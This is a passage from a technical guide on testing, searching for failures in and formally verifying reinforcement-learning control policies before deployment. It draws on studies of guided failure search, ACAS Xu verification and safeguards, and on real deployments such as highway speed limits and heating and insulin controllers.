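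Testing a fixed policy doesn't show how often it fails in a condition that the test never includes. If nobody tests the robot during a power cut, its failure rate in a power cut could be anything up to 100%.

### Testing under changed conditions

Engineers can also change the conditions on purpose. GS and colleagues added random noise to the sensor readings and actions of their best navigation policy, scaled to the range of each reading or action:

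| Noise | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Actions, 10% | 3.0% |
| Sensors, 5% | 38.9% |
| Sensors, 10% | 67.4% |

The study tested nine combinations of noise and divided the permitted error among them so that all the limits would hold at once. The policy met the 5% standard in all three combinations without sensor noise but in none of the six with it. Yet its failure rate was near 3% under a bounded attack with small disturbances of up to 6% of the range. Passing a test with one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a policy will withstand another.

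Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, designed a test that they compare to a car crash test. They run a trained agent under normal conditions, change something halfway, and compare the result with a control run from the same seeds without the change. The effect is

(changed run, after − before) − (control run, after − before).

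For example, if both runs average 100 in the first half, and then the changed run averages 70 while the control averages 98, the change lowered the average by 28 points. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical until the change, so the control shows exactly what would have happened without it. This repeatability helps here, even though it makes repeated episodes useless for estimating a failure rate.

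They also recommend plotting performance over time. A policy whose return falls steadily from 15 to 5 has the same average as one that stays at 10, but an operator would much prefer the second.

Fujimoto and colleagues altered Atari screen images to disrupt the decisions of A2C and PPO agents. The PPO agents scored higher in normal play but generally lost at least as much as the A2C agents under constant attack. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO usually had the higher forecast score again, though the difference was clear only in Pong. Which policy is better therefore depends partly on how often the disturbance occurs.

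The second experiment used five cooperating agents in a simulated power system. Replacing one or two with agents from another trained group had little effect, but replacing three lowered performance sharply. A single untrained replacement lowered it more than three trained ones did. A test with only one trained replacement would have made the group look robust.

The same approach works for pass-or-fail results. Suppose an engineer runs a policy twice from each of 3,000 starting states, once normally and once with delayed sensor readings. From 12 of those states, the policy fails only with the delay, and from none does it fail only without the delay. If the delay were as likely to prevent a failure as to cause one, all 12 failures would occur in the same condition in only about one in 2,000 such tests. The engineer can then replay the runs from those 12 states to see what went wrong.

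## Searching for the worst case and proving its absence

A policy that fails once in a million episodes will pass almost any random test that is practical to run. An engineer can instead search the situations most likely to cause failures, or try to prove that the policy cannot fail in a specified way.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how easily random testing can miss a dangerous fault. They trained some agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing and others to drive a simulated car. Each humanoid episode began from a random standing pose, and each driving episode used a randomly generated track. Falling or hitting a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The agents used actor-critic methods, not DQNs, but the tests need only the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes, so they would also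 work for a DQN.

After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median of five humanoid agents fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of producing no falls. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, would produce no falls about 6.5% of the time.

### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability that an agent fails from a given start. The final agent fails too rarely to provide training examples, so they used the records of its own training, when it was weaker and failed more often. For each training episode, the predictor receives the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and, where the agent explored at random, how much. It then learns whether the episode ended in failure. (For a DQN, the amount of exploration would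 be ε.)

To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of starts from the same distribution as in normal operation, rates each one with the predictor, and runs the agent only from the start with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Rating a start takes far less time than simulating an episode. Any failure found this way could also happen in normal operation, because the search uses only starts that could occur there.

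The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents:

| Choice of starts | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Starts that caused failures in training | 10,000 | not applicable |
| Highest predicted risk | 33 | 5 |

On the humanoid task, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Replaying old failures is simpler and also helped, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent because that agent had learned to handle every starting condition that once made it fall, though it still fell from others.

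### Turning a biased test into an unbiased estimate

A test that concentrates on difficult starts will exaggerate the failure rate unless the engineer corrects for it. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives each test a weight. If start x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) Σ C_t p(x_t)/q(x_t),

where C_t is 1 if test t failed and 0 otherwise. A start that the test uses ten times as often as normal therefore counts only a tenth as much. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the average of this estimate is Σ q(x) f(x) p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels and leaves Σ p(x) f(x), which is the true failure rate. This holds even if the predictor is poor, provided the test has some chance of using every start from which the policy can fail.

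Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate's variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Since f is unknown, they use the predictor's estimate of f instead.

Suppose a warehouse robot meets a wet floor in 1% of episodes and fails in 10% of those, while on a dry floor it fails once in 100,000 episodes. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 990. If p is how often a floor condition occurs and f is its failure rate, p√f is 0.01 × 0.316 = 0.00316 for the wet floor and 0.99 × 0.00316 = 0.00313 for the dry floor. The best test is therefore about half wet and half dry. Each wet failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry failure 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 episodes produce 50 wet failures and no dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001. This test is about as precise as 26,000 random episodes.

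Such a test needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. On the driving task, it needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. To establish the correct failure rates, Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and five million for the car.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. When the random test ended, 36 of them had never failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the guided estimates, they quickly identified the weaker versions and selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

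An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose the robot fails once in 1,000 episodes on a dry floor, perhaps because of glare, and the predictor has missed this. The true failure rate is then about 0.002. But the 500 dry episodes have a 61% chance of containing no failure, which leaves the estimate at about 0.001. If they contain one failure, the estimate rises to about 0.003. The estimate is right on average, but an engineer who runs the test once will probably get about half the true rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using its estimate if it finds several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

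A guided test with no failures also gives a weaker guarantee than a random test of the same length. For 1,000 random episodes without a failure, the zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. For the half-wet test, the engineer has to multiply that limit by the largest weight, 1.98, which gives about 0.6%.

### Do finished agents fail where earlier ones did?

The predictor can only help if the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. Suppose an icy bend is always 50 times as risky as a straight road, however good the driver. A predictor trained on weak drivers will then also rank the bend first for a strong driver. It may badly overestimate the strong driver's failure rate, but this does no harm because multiplying every prediction by the same number changes neither the ranking nor the best choice of q. The method stops working if late training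 introduces a new kind of failure. This could happen in a DQN because the network uses the same weights for every state, so an update for one state can change the agent's behavior in others.

Later work allows a direct check of this assumption. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, took the training records of three agents that parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a car by camera. They then ran the final agents again from thousands of the recorded starts. The percentages below are approximate and follow from the counts and failure rates they report:

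| Task | Recorded failures that the final agent passes | Final agent's failures from starts recorded as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% |
| Driving (DonkeyCar) | 38% | 44% |

Individual failures therefore carried over poorly, though some of the changes may be due to chance if the same start can end differently on two attempts. The general pattern of failures carried over better. Given one start from which the final agent fails and one from which it succeeds, a simple predictor trained on the old records assigned the failing start the higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to speed up a search, but it is weaker support for an estimated failure rate, which can be far too low if the predictor misses even one common kind of failure.

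These agents failed in between 1% and 13% of episodes, so the same percentages may not hold for a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes. But an engineer can repeat the check with little compute by rerunning the final DQN from a sample of its recorded failures and successes.

### Search-based testing of Q-networks

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) tested actual DQNs. Their program, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, in this case whole episodes.

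STARLA starts from a set of recorded episodes and trains a classifier to predict which ones contain a fault. It then joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where their states are similar, meaning that the network's value for each action falls into the same interval in both. With intervals of width 5, for example, a state with action values of 12 and 17 matches one with values of 14 and 16. Occasionally it also changes a state slightly, such as by altering the angle of the pole, and lets the agent continue from there. After ten rounds it runs the episodes predicted most likely to fail and checks whether they do.

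One DQN had learned to balance a pole on a cart, and a fault meant that the cart left its track. The other drove the underpowered car in Mountain Car, and a fault meant crossing the left edge. With the same number of executed episodes, the average results were:

| Task | Episodes | Faults found by STARLA | Faults found by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
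| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

The gains of 32% and 19% are statistically significant. But the first DQN failed in a third of random episodes, so ten random tests would nearly always have found a failure. The comparison also leaves out the random episodes that STARLA needs at the start. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted those episodes for both methods, the gains fell to 25% and 11%.

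Some of the faults STARLA found may also occur only with inaccurate sensors. The agent would not always follow a joined episode. If it chose a different action during the check, the program replaced the agent's observation with the similar state from the joined episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because real sensors are noisy. An engineer with accurate sensors should replay each fault without these replacements before trying to fix it.

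### Newer searches

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that searching for failures by following low reward gives little guidance when a policy is good, because its reward is high almost everywhere. The paper proposes Prior Random Testing, which uses human knowledge of what makes the task difficult. This method samples more from difficult regions but keeps the tests varied. According to the related-work review in *FairTest* (2026), it halves the effort of finding a failure compared with random testing.

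In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a search program first solves the task. Whenever it reaches a dead end and has to go back, it marks the state where it turned back as a "boundary state". In Super Mario Bros., such a state might be just before a gap, where a late jump is fatal. The tester then starts the agent near these states. This method does not assume that old and new failures are related, but it needs a simulator in which a search can solve the task.

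DreamTest extends the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues. Earlier predictors learn only from each episode's start and outcome, but DreamTest also uses every step in between to learn a model of how the agent and its surroundings behave. For a new start, it simulates several episodes with this model and averages their predicted risk of failure.

Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 real tests and counted a failure only if the training records did not already list its starting state as a failure. Many earlier searches work by altering recorded failures, so they can score well by rediscovering failures the engineer already knows about.

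| New failures in 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best search with DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best search with an older predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random starts | 0.5 | about 3 | about 6 |

The last two figures in the bottom row are estimates that assume random starts fail as often as the recorded ones did. By that estimate, the best older predictor barely beat random testing on DonkeyCar. DreamTest's advantage over the older predictors was statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid.

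If a search finds no faults, the policy may be safe, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. One way to tell is to run the same search on a policy with a known fault, such as an earlier checkpoint. If the search misses that fault, finding none in the final policy gives little reassurance. Success on the earlier checkpoint is more encouraging, but the search could still miss a different kind of fault.

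### Proving something about one decision

A test runs the network on one input at a time, while formal verification covers a whole region of inputs, usually infinitely many. The engineer first states a property, for example that whenever an obstacle is less than half a metre ahead, the DQN assigns braking a higher value than driving on. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

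Many verifiers work by bounding the network's outputs. Suppose a tiny network has one sensor reading x between 0 and 1 as its input, and the value of braking minus the value of driving on is

0.2 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The property holds if this margin is always positive. The first maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the margin lies between −0.3 and 1.2. The lower bound is negative, so this range doesn't prove the property. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of one term with the largest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

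The verifier therefore splits the region in two. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second maximum is 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first maximum is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the margin is also at least 0.2. The property therefore holds for every reading.

Larger networks may need far more splitting. Each unit of the common max(0, z) type is either on or off, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations. In practice, most units cannot switch within a small region, and good verifiers exploit this. But the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the general problem is NP-hard.

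In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to choose between policies for a small wheeled robot. They trained networks with Double DQN and two other methods, using 52 seeds per method and saving five versions from each seed. Each network had nine inputs, two layers of 16 units and three actions: forward, left and right. All 780 networks had reached their target in at least 96% of training episodes, so the success rate gave little reason to prefer one to another.

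The verifier searched for sensor readings at which the robot would drive into an obstacle even though it could have turned away. It also searched for endless loops. Turning left and then right returns the robot to exactly the same position, so a greedy policy that does this once will do it forever. To find these loops, the verifier has to consider several decisions in a row and account for how each turn changes the next input. Amir and colleagues then ran policies on the real robot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged were flawed.

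### From one decision to a whole encounter

A policy can satisfy sensible rules for single decisions and still cause an accident over time. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers computed its rules as a table and, in an early prototype, compressed that table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. Each network has six layers of 50 units, scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left", and issues the one with the best score. The networks select actions much as a greedy DQN does, although they did not learn by trial and error.

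A typical property for one decision is that the system orders a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. To prove that the turn prevents a collision, the verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a limited number of different inputs.
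2. They divided all near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, into 1,267,200 groups.
3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each piece of advice, and kept only the positions from which the networks really give that advice.
4. They repeated the last step until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

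If every chain of earlier positions ends before reaching the starting distance, no encounter can end in a collision, however long it lasts. A chain that does reach the starting distance describes an encounter that ends in a collision.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft controlled by the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that no collisions occur in that range after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found another collision at 964 feet per second, just below the range.

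Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran's random simulations produced about one collision in 21 million encounters when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million such encounters, no collision occurred with the ownship (the aircraft the system guides) flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition shows how far the tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 verifiers. The table shows how many questions the best verifier settled, with either a proof or a counterexample:

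| Task | Size | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, single decisions | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 state variables, up to about 4,000 parameters | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | controller and dynamics both networks | 80 of 80 |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 17 to 19 convolutional layers | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition, selected for difficulty | 7-layer networks | 38 of 60 |

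Three verifiers answered every ACAS Xu question within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer, and the runs on others never finished. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel.

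The number of inputs and decisions is therefore often a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. In a task with images, a verifier might show that slight changes in brightness do not alter a DQN's action in one frame. But an engineer would struggle even to define the set of all images that show a wet floor.

Long episodes cause a different problem. Verifiers usually calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then use it as the starting point for the next. They have to make the region slightly too large to avoid missing a reachable state, and the excess accumulates. If each step enlarges the region by 5%, it is about 130 times too large after 100 steps and will probably include accidents that cannot happen. Bak and Tran avoided this with their grid, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable,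 five variables give ten billion cells and ten variables give 10^20.

A safety certificate describes a set of states that includes every starting state and no accidents. If the verifier proves that no single step under the policy leads out of this set, then no number of steps can, so it doesn't have to follow the steps one by one. Suppose position 0 on the cart's five-position track were dangerous. Checking that the DQN moves right at positions 1, 2 and 3 would be enough to prove that a cart starting at any of them never reaches position 0. For a realistic task, someone has to find a suitable set first, often by training another network to describe it, and the competition's examples have at most six state variables.

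If a verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer can retrain the policy or try to repair it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the calculated future states to work out how a controller must change to pass verification. Either way, the engineer has to verify and test the new network.

### What a proof takes for granted

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a pilot or autopilot that obeys at once, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They also checked for collisions only once a second. These assumptions make their counterexamples more convincing, since the system fails even under ideal conditions, but weaken the proof for fast aircraft. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs, so an operator who relied on it would have to round the inputs in the real system too.

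The verifier can be wrong as well. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while the runner-up, much of which was written by AI, had no such errors. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, which can change its choice when two actions have almost equal values. An engineer can guard against both problems by checking important proofs with a second tool and requiring a small margin between the values of the safe and unsafe actions.

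The property being proved may leave out the danger. A verifier could prove that the warehouse robot never enters an aisle when its camera reports a person there. If the camera failed to detect someone crouching behind a box, the robot could hit them and the proof would still be correct. To find that failure, the engineer has to test the camera and the policy together.

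## Matching the evidence to the decision to deploy

No test or proof covers everything that could go wrong, so an engineer has to decide when the evidence is good enough. How much evidence they need depends mainly on how often the policy will run and how much harm a failure would do.

### Failure budgets

A failure budget is the number of failures that the people responsible would tolerate over the whole period of use. Dividing it by the number of episodes in that period gives the highest failure rate the policy can have. Even a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 episodes allows 100 failures over 100,000 episodes.

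| Target for 100,000 episodes of use | Required failure rate | Clean test episodes needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 failures on average | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| No more than 10 on average | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| No more than 1 on average | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 95% chance of no failure at all | 1 in 1.95 million | 5.8 million |

The last two rows differ because an average of one failure still leaves a 63% chance of at least one. The engineer also has to count every copy of the controller. At one episode a day each, 50 copies complete more than 180,000 episodes in ten years.

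### A pump that fills a roof tank

Suppose a DQN controls the pump that fills the water tank on an apartment building. Every ten minutes it picks one of four speeds, including off, and an episode is one day. In the engineer's only training run, the electricity cost leveled off at €6.20 per day with ε at 0.05. The existing float switch costs €7.00 per day on the same simulated days. If the DQN lets the tank fall below a quarter full, the float switch takes over, which adds €20 to that day's cost.

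With ε at zero, the checkpoint costs €5.90 per day, which saves €1.10. It saves money overall if it fails on fewer than 5.5% of days (1.10/20). The owner prefers a limit of 1 day in 100, which allows about seven failures in two years. Those failures would cost about €150, while the checkpoint would save about €800.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Result that stops deployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
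| Flat training curve | The average return has stopped improving | Repeated collapses that also affect the greedy policy | None beyond training |
| Greedy test against the float switch | The policy is cheaper in the simulator | €7.00 or more per day | 10 minutes |
| 299 new simulated days without a failure | It fails on fewer than 1 in 100 simulated days | Any failure | 10 minutes |
| Two weeks of recording its choices without using them | Real sensor readings resemble simulated ones | A missing sensor or readings outside the trained range | Two weeks' delay |
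| 60-day live trial with the float switch connected | It works in this building | A third takeover by the float switch | At most €60 in takeovers |

Even if the live trial has no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, and that figure assumes that the days are independent. This risk is acceptable because the owner can lose very little during the trial and can switch back at any time. If every result is good, the owner should use the DQN and keep the float switch connected. More training runs would add little, since the owner needs only this one network, and a formal proof would probably cost more than the pump could ever save.

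### The same pump in a chemical plant

Now suppose a DQN with an equally flat curve controls the cooling pumps of chemical reactors at 20 plants. If cooling stops for too long, a reactor can overheat and injure people. Over ten years, the plants would run a total of 73,000 daily episodes. If the operators accept at most a 1% chance of an accident over those ten years, the accident rate must be no higher than about 1 in 7.3 million episodes.

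Random testing would take about 22 million clean days. At two seconds per simulated day, 500 computers could finish in about a day, but one real plant would need 60,000 years. The simulated test is feasible, but it cannot cover events the simulator leaves out, such as a blocked pipe.

A better plan is to rely less on the policy by adding a simple trip, with its own temperature sensor, that starts a backup pump when the reactor gets too hot. If the trip fails once in 10,000 times, the plants still meet the target even if the policy lets the reactor get hot enough to activate it once every 730 days. Showing that the policy stays within that limit takes only about 2,200 days of operation without the trip activating.

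This calculation assumes that the policy and the trip fail independently. Suppose 1% of the policy's failures have a cause that also disables the trip, such as a power cut that stops both pumps. The accident rate is then about 1 in 72,000 days, or roughly one accident over the ten years.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Result that stops deployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 further training runs, all good | At most 5% of runs are bad, so a hidden fault is less likely | A bad run with a fault that the other tests would miss | 15 days of computing at six hours per run |
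| 2,200 clean simulated days | The policy needs the trip less than once in 730 days | Any failure | 75 minutes |
| Guided search with blocked pipes and stuck valves | The search finds no fault that defeats both policy and trip | Any simulated accident | Weeks of modelling |
| Formal proof | The network never chooses "off" above a set temperature reading | A counterexample | Weeks of specialist work |
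| Inspection and tests of the real trip | It works and shares no sensor or power supply with the pump | A failed test or a shared part | Plant downtime |
| Three months of recorded but unused choices | The policy behaves sensibly on real readings | An unexplained "off" while the reactor is hot | Three months' delay |

The operators cannot confirm the trip's 1-in-10,000 figure themselves, because that would take 30,000 trials without a failure, so they need failure records from many identical devices. If they can't get those records, or can't make the trip independent, they should keep the existing controller even if the DQN has never failed a test.

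### What each safeguard depends on

The trip is one of several safeguards that reduce how much an engineer has to prove about the policy. Another is an action filter, which removes forbidden actions before the DQN takes the highest-valued action that remains. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home-heating trial in which a fixed rule barred thermostat settings below 17°C, whatever the learned controller chose. A filter depends on someone having thought of the right rule, and the 17°C limit, for example, does not prevent overheating.

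Some dangers build up over many actions that each look harmless. A more complex filter, called a shield, therefore checks whether a backup controller could still recover after the proposed action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a shield kept a simulated hopping robot perfectly safe, but by overriding the learned policy at every step. The paper concludes that results depend critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the set of states verified as safe. Engineers should log how often a safeguard overrides the learned policy, because a perfect safety record may be evidence only about the backup controller.

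A conventional fallback controller has to take over early enough to prevent a failure. Suppose the roof tank loses 15% of its capacity per hour in the morning and the float switch takes an hour to restore the flow. If the switch takes over when the tank is 25% full, the level drops to 10% before the flow returns, but if it takes over at 10%, the tank runs empty. The engineer should test the fallback from the states the policy might leave the system in.

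In shadow operation, the policy receives live data and the program records its choices without carrying them out. This reveals bad inputs and odd decisions at no risk. But the old controller's actions still determine which situations arise, so a DQN that would have drained the tank is never tested on a nearly empty one.

A staged release starts with one site and adds others gradually. It limits how many people an unexpected fault can affect, if each stage lasts long enough and the operator can go back. It cannot show that a rare accident is rare enough, because thirty days without a failure at one plant rule out only daily failure rates above about 10%.

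Monitoring works only if it measures something that changes before the harm occurs and someone has the authority to switch the policy off. Useful signals include sensor readings outside the tested range, filter overrides and takeovers by the fallback. The engineer should set the thresholds before release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result.

### Speed limits on a highway

One of the largest documented deployments uses most of these safeguards. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a ... Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that has set the limits on 67 electronic signs along Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 2024. It chooses limits from 30 to 70 mph every 30 seconds. It was trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, rather than DQN.

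The team trained the policy for eight signs in a traffic simulator and tested it on 34 signs in the same simulator. They ran it in shadow mode on live traffic data before giving it control. Each new software version still runs on live data for about a month before acceptance tests and release.

An action filter prevents any sign from showing more than 10 mph above the next sign down the road, and further rules correct limits that don't match the traffic. The paper's headline figure, that these further rules leave up to 98% of the policy's decisions unchanged, excludes signs with a lower maximum limit. With those signs included, the rules leave 81% of decisions unchanged westbound and 87% eastbound. Corrections were also more common at peak hours, when the choice of limit matters most.

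Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the earlier rule-based controller, which they ran in shadow mode. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the learned policy gave a correct warning 88.6% of the time and the older controller 74.4%, as measured with detailed camera data. The learned policy scored 98.0% when measured with the coarser radar data it uses as input, so engineers should judge a controller with measurements it doesn't rely on.

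The evidence on crashes is weaker. Crashes near signs that were showing a reduced limit (or would have been, in the year before the system started) fell from 18.4 to 15.8 per month, or 14%. Crashes near inactive signs rose by 12%, and the total barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6%. The abstract gives a 26% reduction, which appears to combine the 14% fall with the 12% rise. The year after the start also includes months of rule-based control, so we can't tell from these numbers what the learned policy contributed.

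### Thirteen days in an occupied house

A smaller, more recent trial shows what evidence can be enough for a reversible use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed policy that controlled the heat pump and floor heating of a house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The policy was trained with TQC, an actor-critic method, in a simulation of the building. Indoor temperatures stayed mostly within the agreed range, with brief peaks less than 1°C above it in one zone.

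In the simulator, one bedroom had fallen up to 2°C below its limit in the coldest months, and a spring trial could not show whether this would happen in the real house. The trial also did not compare the policy with an ordinary controller in the house. It therefore supports the claim that the policy can run the system in mild weather, but not that it saves energy or works in winter.

It also exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation. Two simulated sensor readings were unavailable in the real house, so the team had to retrain. Showers with the bathroom door open caused jumps in humidity. The wireless relays that operate the valves can lose their connection inside metal cabinets, which can delay a command until the next decision half an hour later. Shadow operation would probably have revealed the first two problems but not the third, because shadow commands never reach a valve.

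According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an earlier review found that only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies on building control applied their method in a real building.

### A simulated insulin controller

A policy that doses insulin can kill a patient, so its developers need to know how training choices affect rare failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained policies for 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, but no information about meals, and set the next dose. A test episode lasted ten days and counted as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. The target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

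The learner was SAC, not a DQN. Fox and colleagues tried a DQN first but found it impractical to draw up a list of doses that covered a whole day's needs and still allowed safe exploration. Several choices greatly reduced the failure rate:

| Choice | Simulated patients | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for ending an episode at a dangerous glucose level | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
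| New random seed for meals and sensor noise in every training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |
| Half of the network's output range means "no insulin" | 1 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Best of three training runs, chosen on validation data | 30 | 0.07% | 0.00% |

A termination penalty of 100,000 corrected a flaw in the reward. Every reward was negative and an episode ended when glucose became extreme, so a policy could improve its total by driving glucose to an extreme early. Varying the seeds exposed the policy to more combinations of meals and noise, though one adult accounted for most of the failures when the seeds were not varied.

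The last row is uncertain because it rests on very few failures. A rate of 0.07% is about six failures in 9,000 episodes, and the chosen runs had none in 3,000. If the six failures were spread at random over the three runs for each patient, picking one run per patient at random would avoid all six about 9% of the time. Zero failures in 3,000 episodes is also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.1%.

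The choice of checkpoint mattered even more. When Fox and colleagues used the final checkpoint of each run, almost half of the test episodes ended in a catastrophic failure. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average risk on validation data reduced that to nearly a fifth. The failure rate fell to 0.07% only when they first discarded every checkpoint that had let glucose leave a safe range during validation. The validation and test episodes used different seeds, so this selection did not inflate the test result.

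They also tried a method that needs less training, which takes a policy trained for one patient and continues training it for another. These policies failed in 20 of 9,000 episodes. None of the failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

Twenty failures in 9,000 episodes is a rate of 0.22%. Each episode lasts ten days, so this is one failure per 4,500 days, and a person who used such a policy for ten years would have about a 56% chance of at least one failure. The real risk could be lower, because real patients eat sugar when their glucose falls and the simulated patients never did. It could also be higher if the simulator leaves out other dangers.

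### Exploration and retraining in use

Exploration should normally be off after deployment, because a test of the greedy policy does not cover random actions. The pump's DQN makes 144 decisions a day, so with ε at 0.01 it would switch the pump off at random about once every three days. If the greedy policy gets stuck, the engineer should test a version with random actions and deploy exactly that version. A controller that has to keep learning can at least start from known behaviour. In the home-heating trial with the 17°C limit, the agent began by copying the old controller instead of trying actions at random.

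Retraining creates a new policy, so tests of the old one no longer apply and could mislead. In the insulin study, the transferred policies had a failure rate of 0% before any training on the new patient, 0.5% after five rounds, and 0.22% at the end. Average control improved over the same training. The transferred policies beat a conventional controller in about 40% of episodes at first and in about 60% after ten rounds.

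After retraining, the engineer can reuse the test programs, the collection of dangerous states and the evidence about an unchanged trip, but has to run the policy tests again from the beginning. For the reactor pump, simulating 2,200 days takes just over an hour, but the policy also has to spend another three months in shadow mode, which is a good reason not to retrain often.

A change in the environment can also invalidate earlier tests, even if the policy stays the same. McFadden and colleagues trained a policy to defend a simulated computer network, where the best possible score is 0. It scored −17.2 when it moved before the attacker, as in training, and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

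### What regulators ask for

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later.

EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its latest guidance paper on AI, which was open for comments until 12 August 2026. The draft does include reinforcement learning, and it addresses "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The previous edition already had a chapter on adjusting requirements to the level of risk. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

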